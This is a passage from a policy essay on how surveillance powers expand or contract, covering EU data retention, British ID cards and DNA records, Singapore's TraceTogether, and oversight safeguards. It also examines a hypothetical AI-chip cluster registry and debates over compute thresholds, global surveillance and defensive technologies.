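In 2006, after the Madrid and London bombings, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, though not their contents, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in April 2014, after the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and others challenged it. The court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime and did not properly limit access to the records.

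The ruling ended the EU-wide duty but left national laws in place, and Britain passed a replacement law in four days that July. In *Tele2* (2016), the court went further and ruled against general data retention for fighting crime. It also required independent approval before police could see the records, which led Sweden to put prosecutors in charge of approving access in 2019. Naarttijärvi considers European courts the main restraint on surveillance, but notes that they tend to demand safeguards rather than rule out a form of surveillance. Governments can therefore bring a power back with better safeguards, and may later weaken those safeguards.

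British identity cards ended because of an election. A 2006 law created the cards and a national register, but both parties in the coalition that took office in 2010 had opposed the scheme, partly because of its cost. They abolished the cards within a year and destroyed the register. This was easier because only about 15,000 people had a card when the coalition took office, so almost nobody relied on one yet.

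A widely used system can still be abolished. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records. That December, a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The judges who heard his appeal criticised the police for routinely demanding a wartime document in peacetime, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. The government revived the idea in 2006 and again in September 2025, when it announced a digital identity scheme. A few months later, it dropped plans to make workers use the scheme.

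The reduction in DNA records began with two people from Sheffield, an 11-year-old boy acquitted of attempted robbery and Michael Marper, whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped. Police in England and Wales could keep the DNA of people who had not been convicted indefinitely. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that this violated the pair's right to private life.

After Parliament changed the law in 2012, the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of innocent people and children. They also destroyed over 7 million physical samples. The share of crime-scene profiles that matched somebody in the database stayed at about 60 per cent or higher. The database clearly remained useful, although a few of the deleted profiles might have helped solve serious crimes.

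The US chemical security programme was a narrow form of monitoring, and it lapsed without Congress voting to end it. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required sites with large enough quantities of certain dangerous chemicals to report them to the government. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to adopt security plans, accept inspections and have staff checked against a terrorist watch list. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and its legal authority expired. More than two years later, Congress had not revived it.

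The chemical programme lost its power to inspect as soon as it lapsed, whereas Section 702 kept operating under existing court orders after its own lapse. An expiry date can therefore end a limited and widely supported programme while a much broader one continues. None of the four powers ended because its operators decided they no longer needed it.

### The powers nobody writes about

These four cases disprove the claim that expansion is inevitable, but they don't show how common contraction is. Scandals lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while few people study powers that never expanded, such as a chemical register that officials used only for chemicals.

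Published cases could badly overstate how often powers widen. Suppose a country has 100 monitoring powers and ten of them widen. If researchers study eight of those ten, but only four or five of the other 90, about two-thirds of the published cases will involve widening, even though only a tenth of the powers widened. Secrecy biases the record the other way, because some powers may have widened without the public finding out.

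The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 of its provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, including Section 215, which lapsed in 2020. This suggests that expiry dates often fail to end a power the first time they come up, but the evidence is limited because all 16 provisions belonged to one law passed after one attack.

Estimates of how often government agencies end depend on which agencies are counted. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of 175 American government organisations that existed in 1923 were still there 50 years later. But organisations that had already lasted until 1923 may have been unusually durable. In 2002 David Lewis examined agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 62 per cent had ended by 1997. Changes in political control were one of the main causes.

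Neither study settles the question for surveillance, because when an agency ends, another may take over its powers. To settle it, researchers would have to list every monitoring power created in a given period, including the routine ones, and track what happened to each. No one seems to have published such a count, so the rate at which monitoring powers widen or shrink is unknown.

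## Which rules keep a monitoring system narrow?

The most reliable way to keep a monitoring system narrow is to collect only the information it needs and delete it quickly. Legal limits on how officials use the records also help, but a later government can repeal them and may be able to dismiss the people who oversee compliance. Singapore's covid-19 contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, combined several kinds of limit, but ministers misdescribed the limit that mattered most to users.

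### TraceTogether

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones near each other exchanged Bluetooth signals, and each kept an encrypted record of the encounter. According to Smart Nation's *Factsheet on TraceTogether* (2020), the app collected no location data and deleted its records after 21 days, a period the government later extended to 25. The records went to the health ministry only if an infected user agreed to upload them.

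In June the government announced a wearable token for people without smartphones. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, promised that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (Lay, 2020, *Wearable TraceTogether tokens have no internet connectivity, to be distributed mid-June 2020*). But the police had already asked for TraceTogether data while investigating a murder that May. They got nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app.

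The police could ask for TraceTogether data because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. He learned of the mistake in late October, after a member of the public asked him about murder cases, according to Mothership (2021). Ministers then discussed for weeks whether to exempt the data from the code. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when another minister answered a question in Parliament. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why the government had taken months to correct the assurances.

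Some users said they would use TraceTogether less, but few left. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. By the end of April, 1,155 people had asked to leave and 4.9 million remained, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). These figures probably understate the loss of trust, because anyone could stay registered and leave the token at home. The government had also said that people would eventually need the app or token to enter many public places, which gave them a reason to stay registered.

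Parliament passed a law on the data on 2 February, the day after the government introduced it. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) lets officials use the data only for contact tracing, except that police may use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. These restrictions override any other law that would allow access, which closes the gap Balakrishnan had missed. People may refuse an unlawful demand for their data, and an official who misuses it faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. Ministers cannot add offences to the list without going back to Parliament.

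The law also made permanent some of what Balakrishnan had said would not happen. The Progress Singapore Party voted against it and asked the government to keep its original promise (Fan, 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*). Other MPs wanted the police to have wider access, such as for investigating less serious sexual offences. The government refused, as Tan (2021) explained in his speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. Requests needed approval only from the police's own investigation department, not a judge.

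Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) says the police had made no further requests by April 2022. In early 2024 the government announced that it had dismantled the servers and deleted the remaining data, except for data from the 2020 murder case. Balakrishnan had said that data used in investigations would be deleted once court proceedings ended, but MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) explains that the police will keep this data indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction. That is a good reason, but it also shows how an exception can last longer than first announced. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit, without which the public has to trust that the data was deleted.

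TraceTogether stayed fairly narrow in practice. Because the records were on people's own devices, the police never had a central file of everyone's contacts to search. But they could still demand a particular person's phone, which Balakrishnan had overlooked when he gave his assurance.

### How the limits fail

*Purpose limitation* prevents officials from openly reusing data. It fails when another law overrides it, as in Singapore, or when the purpose is so vague that almost anything fits, as in the American phone programme.

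A system cannot hand over data it never collected. TraceTogether could not show where a suspect had been because it didn't record locations. This limit fails if somebody later adds the missing information or another organisation already holds it.

Short retention periods prevent officials from searching far into the past, unless they have copied the data. Short retention suits contact tracing better than some other kinds of monitoring. Nuclear inspectors, for instance, need old accounting records to work out how much plutonium a country should have.

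Separating the monitoring body from the police prevents officers from browsing its data casually, since they have to ask for what they want. Sweden's experience with its signals intelligence agency shows how a series of reasonable-sounding amendments can weaken this separation.

Judicial approval forces officials to give reasons to someone outside their agency. It is weaker when a judge approves a whole programme rather than a particular search. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, both a minister and a judge must approve warrants for bulk surveillance. Looney (2023), in *Bulk Surveillance Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, argues that this double approval still cannot account for the harm such powers do. He thinks the European Court of Human Rights focuses too much on approval beforehand and review afterwards, and neglects the stage when analysts examine and combine the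 data. Requiring a judge to approve each search for a named person would add some oversight at that stage.

The best evidence that audits, published counts and penalties work is the steep fall in the FBI's reported searches for Americans in Section 702 data. Bonuses and promotions for the bureau's field office leaders now also depend partly on compliance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes an official staff report that credits the reforms with deterring unnecessary searches. That is plausible, but the reforms came close together, so nobody can tell which worked. The staff also worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches.

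A published count of searches is useful only if it defines a search properly. According to the same account, the FBI now records each use of its participants filter because the Justice Department has decided that using the filter counts as a search.

A sunset clause forces legislators to vote if they want to keep a power, but collection can continue after the law lapses, as it can under Section 702. To prevent that, the clause has to end existing orders on the same date and specify what happens to the stored data.

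Requiring legislation to change a threshold or search list stops officials from quietly expanding monitoring. It does not help when a fixed threshold captures more over time, as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash has because of inflation. Legislators could index such a threshold to inflation or give it its own expiry date.

### A watchdog without a quorum

Audits also need auditors whom the government cannot easily remove. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the American watchdog that had examined both the phone programme and Section 702, was supposed to have five members from both parties. On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, including the chair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). Because one Republican seat was already empty, the dismissals left the board with one member, too few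 to take formal decisions.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a federal judge ruled their removal illegal, but on 1 July an appeals court suspended the ruling. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit judges noted that the board's statute set no limit on dismissal. They declined to infer one, even though the board had lost its quorum, because it gives advice and doesn't decide cases.

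The appeals court heard the full case in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. Any decision will come after the end of Felten's term, which could not have run beyond January 2026.

The board's staff still produced the April 2026 report on Section 702. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) calls the programme's oversight bodies "deliberately disabled", which seems too strong for the board, since its staff could still examine the FBI's searches. But staff cannot vote, so Congress had to decide on renewal in 2026 without a new recommendation from the board's members like their 2023 one on court approval. LeBlanc told Just Security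 that Europeans were also worried, because an agreement on transferring their data to the US relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

Clearer wording in the statute might not be enough to protect a future board. The blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) says the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended removal protections for independent agencies. If that is right, Congress would do better to give the board's job to auditors who work for Congress, as GAO's do.

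### Limits that take time to undo

Physical and technical limits on a monitoring system are slower to undo than legal ones. Singapore's Parliament restricted police access to TraceTogether data in two days, and it could have removed the restriction just as fast. In February 2023 the government called the system "dormant" and kept people's registration details so that it could restart the system quickly (Ong, 2023, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*). Once it had deleted those details and dismantled the servers, restarting the system would have required building new infrastructure and registering almost five million people again.

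A determined government could still do that, but the delay would give courts, legislators and the public a chance to notice and object, and the deleted records would still be gone. Splitting encryption keys among several agencies can cause a similar delay if the agencies are truly independent.

### A registry of large AI clusters

Suppose a country requires the owner of any cluster of 5,000 or more advanced AI chips to register it. The registry lists the owner, the address, and the number and type of chips. It does not include customers, staff, prices or what the chips are computing. A separate agency runs the registry, deletes outdated entries after three years, and shares records with other agencies only with a judge's approval. It publishes the number of requests, and outside auditors check its logs. The law sets the threshold and the contents of each entry, punishes misuse, and expires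 after five years unless the legislature renews it.

A later government asks for the records for three new purposes: to collect taxes, to find foreigners working illegally, and to locate a political group's computing. The table shows what each rule would do.

| Rule | Tax | Immigration | Political group | Under a hostile executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Bars the request | Bars the request | Bars the request | Works only if courts enforce it |
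| Not collecting data | Little help, since chip counts indicate a firm's assets | Leaves no staff names to hand over | Leaves no customers to search | Holds until somebody collects the data |
| Short retention | Makes old tax bills harder to check | Little effect | Hides past ownership | Holds for deleted records |
| Separate agency | Officials must ask | Officials must ask | Officials must ask | Weak if the executive can replace its head |
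| Judicial approval | Likely to allow some requests about one firm | Should block a general search | Should block a search without evidence of a crime | Holds if judges are independent and officials obey |
| Independent audit | May reveal secret copying | May reveal secret copying | May reveal secret copying | Weak if the executive can dismiss the auditors |
| Published counts | Show a rise in requests | Show a rise in requests | Could hide one important request in a total | Weak if officials stop publishing or change the definition |
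| Penalties | Deter informal sharing | Deter informal sharing | Deter informal sharing | Weak if prosecutors won't act |
| Sunset clause | No effect before expiry | No effect before expiry | No effect before expiry | Holds if the legislature refuses to renew |
| Legislation to change the list | No effect on clusters already listed | Stops officials from adding staff names | Stops officials from adding small clusters | Holds if the legislature is independent |

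The tax request is the most likely to succeed because it sounds reasonable. At the price of the smuggled servers described earlier, 5,000 chips would cost about $175 million, and a tax inspector might want to compare that with the company's accounts. But the inspector can already demand the accounts. If registration led to higher tax bills, some owners would split their clusters to stay below the threshold, making the registry less useful for finding dangerous projects.

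Immigration officers would learn little from the registry itself, since it contains no employee names. They might learn more from the files that build up alongside it, such as inspectors' visitor logs, interview notes and whistleblower reports, so the same limits need to cover those files.

A political group that rents 50 chips would not appear in the registry, because the entry names the data centre's owner. But the government could still demand customer lists from cloud companies under its ordinary legal powers, much as Singapore's police could demand a phone. If the legislature voted to add customers to the registry, the companies could probably supply the names within weeks. The law would therefore also have to restrict access to the companies' own records.

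The strongest protection against a hostile executive is never having collected the data, or having already deleted it. The next strongest are judicial approval, sunset clauses and requiring legislation to widen the registry, because each lets another branch of government refuse. Audits, counts and penalties mostly detect or punish misuse by individual officials, so they protect much less when the executive orders the misuse. Letting registered companies and their customers sue over misuse would help, since they would not have to wait for a prosecutor.

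### When strict limits hide a threat

Strict limits can also keep information from people who urgently need it. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would take part in the 11 September attacks. The 9/11 Commission later found that officials had kept an experienced criminal investigator out of the search because they misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. Nobody knows whether the investigator would have found al-Mihdhar in time.

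The cluster registry could cause a similar delay. Suppose investigators learn that somebody is using a stolen AI model to attack hospitals from a rented cluster, but don't know which cluster. They could use the registry to find the owners to contact, but not to identify the customer. A judge can waive a legal limit within hours, but that wouldn't help here because the registry never collected customer data.

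Singapore's ministers defended police access with examples of this kind. Balakrishnan asked which member of Parliament would refuse to unlock a kidnapped child's token for the parents, and Tan described police trying to prevent a second terrorist attack. These are good arguments for an emergency exception, but the law also lets police use the data to investigate murders and rapes when nobody is still in danger, and drug offences that carry the death penalty. Australia barred its police from using data from its own contact-tracing app. The Singapore police's single request produced nothing useful, which suggests that a narrower exception would have done little to hinder their investigations, at least up to April 2022.

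If a registry allows no exceptions, legislators might hurriedly write a very broad one after an attack, as Congress did with parts of the Patriot Act. A narrow exception agreed on in advance would be safer. It would apply only when there is an imminent threat to life, and only to records about a particular site or owner. The head of the registry could release those records at once, and a judge would review the decision within, say, 48 hours. Similarly, FISA lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance but requires an application to the court within seven days.

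If the judge disagreed, the police would have to delete the records and could not use them as evidence. The registry would tell the owner once it was safe, and include the case in its published count. Tax and immigration enforcement would never qualify. A hostile government could still invent an emergency to look for a political group, and officers can't forget what they have read, but each false claim would expose a few records and soon come before a judge.

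## What if dangerous capabilities stop needing rare materials?

A registry of AI clusters with 5,000 or more chips is useful only while a dangerous model takes thousands of chips to build. If better algorithms cut that to a few dozen, the government must either lower the threshold and register many more harmless owners, or keep it and miss the projects it most wants to find. This is the strongest challenge to narrow monitoring, because it would arise even if every official obeyed the law.

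Biology faces the same problem as benchtop synthesisers spread. Uranium is less exposed, because physics fixes roughly how much of it a bomb needs.

### How quickly could the threshold erode?

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Suppose developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so that the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years:

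chips needed = 32,000 / *r*ᵗ

| Fall in compute needed | Chips after 3 years | Chips after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (halves every 14 months) | 5,400 | 1,600 |
| Threefold a year | 1,200 | 130 |
| 5.3-fold a year (halves every 5 months) | 220 | 8 |
| Sixfold a year | 150 | 4 |

The threefold rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. After five years, that range is the difference between needing eight chips and needing 1,600. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold.

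A small group might benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) traces most past gains to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. But progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of average progress.

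Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can download a finished model without waiting for any of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The gap changes with each major release, but on these figures a threshold that looks safe for five years could protect for less than two years, or even just a few months.

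### Who would fall under a low threshold?

Some proposals therefore set the threshold very low from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent this.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to disclose its code and training data. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

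The training ban would affect many developers besides the leading companies. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The chip rule would cover every supercomputer, as well as any start-up or university department with three eight-chip servers in one building. Small owners might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Hardly any private individuals own that much hardware, and a few old games consoles would fall far below the threshold.

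Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggest an even lower limit of eight of the most advanced chips from 2024 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, in the book's online supplement, defends this limit and puts the price of nine such chips at $270,000 or more. It argues that the limit should err on the low side, because setting it too high kills everyone, while setting it too low holds up a few interesting projects. That follows if they are right about the danger, but the same reasoning would also justify a limit of four chips, or one.

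A low limit is also hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could fairly easily find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They propose a limit of 16, and would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower that limit immediately for security reasons. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, but no legislature would have to vote.

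The limit would probably have to keep falling. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky had already called for a ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. So the treaty also bans research that would make AI training more efficient.

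### Watching more people

Bostrom reasons that if anybody can acquire a catastrophic weapon, the state needs to be able to watch everybody. His argument covers only stopping acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, so it does not support using this surveillance against protesters. Only rules would keep the system to that narrow purpose, and governments have often loosened rules of this kind.

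Monitoring would also have to cover every country. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters terrorists, and thinks effective global governance could compel it to comply.

He thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He is predicting this, not recommending it. His prediction suggests that the limits on such a system would come under the most pressure when the system was most powerful.

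Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people who then want to destroy civilization. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. The effect on risk might also be modest, because on Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the number of people who would destroy civilization should increase the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

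### Are powerful states a greater danger?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, makes the more serious objection that a state strong enough to monitor everyone would itself be a leading source of catastrophe. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history inside their own borders. A world state would need to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals, and build the most dangerous weapons for itself. A faction could also capture it. And states often fail to fix problems they already have the power to fix, such as wasteful farm subsidies, so giving them more power doesn't mean they will use it well.

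History gives this argument some support. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which government policy largely caused, killed perhaps 30 million people, or about 1 per cent of the world's population. Tabarrok accepts that no such event has killed the 15 per cent that Bostrom counts as devastation. But no terrorist has killed anywhere near 1 per cent. That could change if weapons of mass destruction became easy to make, as Bostrom fears.

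The economist Bryan Caplan worries that tyranny could become permanent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argued that past totalitarian regimes softened because leaders died and their successors lost their zeal, and because people could see that life was better in freer countries. Better surveillance could help a regime keep out disloyal successors, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never fell, and rose to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. Caplan admitted that these estimates involved guesswork, but he apparently sees world government as much more dangerous than surveillance by many separate states.

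One reply is that strong surveillance could last only until better protection arrived. Tabarrok answers that this works only if somebody has a reliable way to take the power back. Courts, elections and expiry dates have all ended monitoring powers, but a government that could watch every judge and opposition politician might defeat all three.

Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a private company built a controllable superintelligence, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power. This is a good reason to worry about AI companies, but it persuades only people who think such a system is achievable fairly soon. Tabarrok's argument is also much weaker against narrow monitoring than against a global surveillance state. He accepts that moderate international policing of nuclear weapons and similarly dangerous technologies could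 prevent some disasters with few downsides.

### Slowing the spread

A second response is to delay the moment when a capability becomes cheap to acquire. Bostrom calls for *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible invention arrives eventually, a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the pathogen.

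For AI, this could mean keeping the weights of the most capable models private. That would give other people time to prepare but also leave a few companies in control of those models. MIRI's research ban would go further and stop work on more capable general models, with exceptions for narrower uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Barnett and colleagues also list monitoring researchers' computers as a possible measure.

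The ban would keep the chip threshold meaningful by monitoring scientists as well as chips. This monitoring would cover tens of thousands of specialists, far fewer than eight billion people, but the files would describe their ideas, conversations and employers. The treaty's supporters would have to show that these files would not end up like those of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Tabarrok objects that such bans also hold back inventions that could protect people. They also restrict the wrong people, since American power companies would obey a US ban on enriching uranium with lasers but North Korea would not. Supporters could reply that a ban slows even those who ignore it, since a secret project with fewer scientists is likely to take longer.

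A ban also needs a way to recognise dangerous research beforehand. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a computer game, that would show which paths lead to danger. He answers the objection that this is too complex by listing experts who wrongly called something impossible, including Orville Wright, who said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these examples also show how badly experts predict technology, and drawing the map would depend on such predictions.

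### Building defences

Defences can reduce the harm from an attack without anyone having to identify the attacker. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, including better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. He prefers defences that don't require a central authority to decide who is trustworthy.

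The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect attempts to keep AI in a few hands to fail because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and they argue that such attempts could also create single points of failure. They prefer many overlapping protections close to where harm occurs. For example, an AI model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email service can check the message for signs of fraud when it arrives.

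It is less alarming that thresholds erode if defenders make good use of the time before a capability spreads. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, somebody with 130 chips reaches today's 10²⁶-operation capability five years after a company with 32,000. Defenders could use the company's model to find and fix software flaws during those years. The policy analyst Helen Toner calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer". But open-weight releases can shorten it to months, and hospitals and water companies are often slow to update their systems.

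Biology offers the best test of this approach, because several defences against outbreaks already exist:

- **Early detection.** Laboratories can look for pathogens in sewage. This is a form of monitoring, but a sample from a large treatment plant mixes the waste of thousands of people and identifies none of them. Testing the sewage of a single building would reveal much more.
- **Vaccines.** In 2020, 326 days passed between the publication of the covid-19 virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. But a fast-spreading and deadlier virus could kill a great many people in 326 days.
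- **Clean indoor air.** Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne germs. In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, lamps using a type of ultraviolet light called far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. Results in real buildings are less clear. A randomised trial of an older type of ultraviolet device in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in infections on its main measure.

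These defences can stop an outbreak together even if each is imperfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air prevents 40 per cent of infections, and early detection and isolation prevent half of the rest, each case leads to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. Preventive policing is harder, because missing one attacker could be enough to start an outbreak. But with a disease as contagious as measles, where each case can infect about 15 people, the same two measures would still leave 4.5 new cases per case. Clean air would also do little against a pathogen that spreads through food or attacks crops.

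Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They think biological weapons may be a case where attack is cheap and adequate protection is infeasible. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might strike first. A better vaccine protects nobody until people receive it, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Buterin accepts part of this concern. In a January 2025 follow-up to his essay, he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two, to give defenders more time.

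Clean air and vaccines still seem worth having whether or not monitoring keeps working, because they also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Air filters would also be difficult for a later government to use against its opponents.

### Accepting some risk

Societies could also decide to accept some danger in order to keep freedom and progress. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that there was no complete cure for the dangers of progress. He thought safety could only be relative and would depend on good day-to-day judgement.

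Accepting a small risk is easier to defend if it is temporary. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 10 per cent over a century, and a 1 per cent annual chance to about 63 per cent. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent far smaller disasters. That seems right, but a remedy can also carry a catastrophic risk, and people who accept Caplan's figures could object to a world surveillance state on the same grounds.

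### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of the dispute is about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, with time for institutions to adapt. If either pair changed their minds, they would probably support different policies. People also disagree about how fast compute requirements will fall, whether a small group with a capable model could really make a weapon, and whether defences would be ready in time. Researchers can directly measure how fast compute requirements are falling, and they can test parts of the other two questions.

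The danger from powerful states is also a factual question, but it is harder to study. No world government has ever existed, and researchers don't even know how often ordinary monitoring powers expand.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose we knew that a global surveillance system would reduce the chance of human extinction this century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of a lasting tyranny from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Someone who cares most about whether future generations exist might accept the system. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction would reject it, and so might someone who thinks nobody should be watched constantly because of what a stranger might do.

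Setting a threshold involves both technical and moral questions. Engineers can estimate how many chips a dangerous project would need in 2030 and how many harmless owners a given limit would cover. Those estimates don't determine how many harmless owners it is fair to inspect to find one dangerous project.
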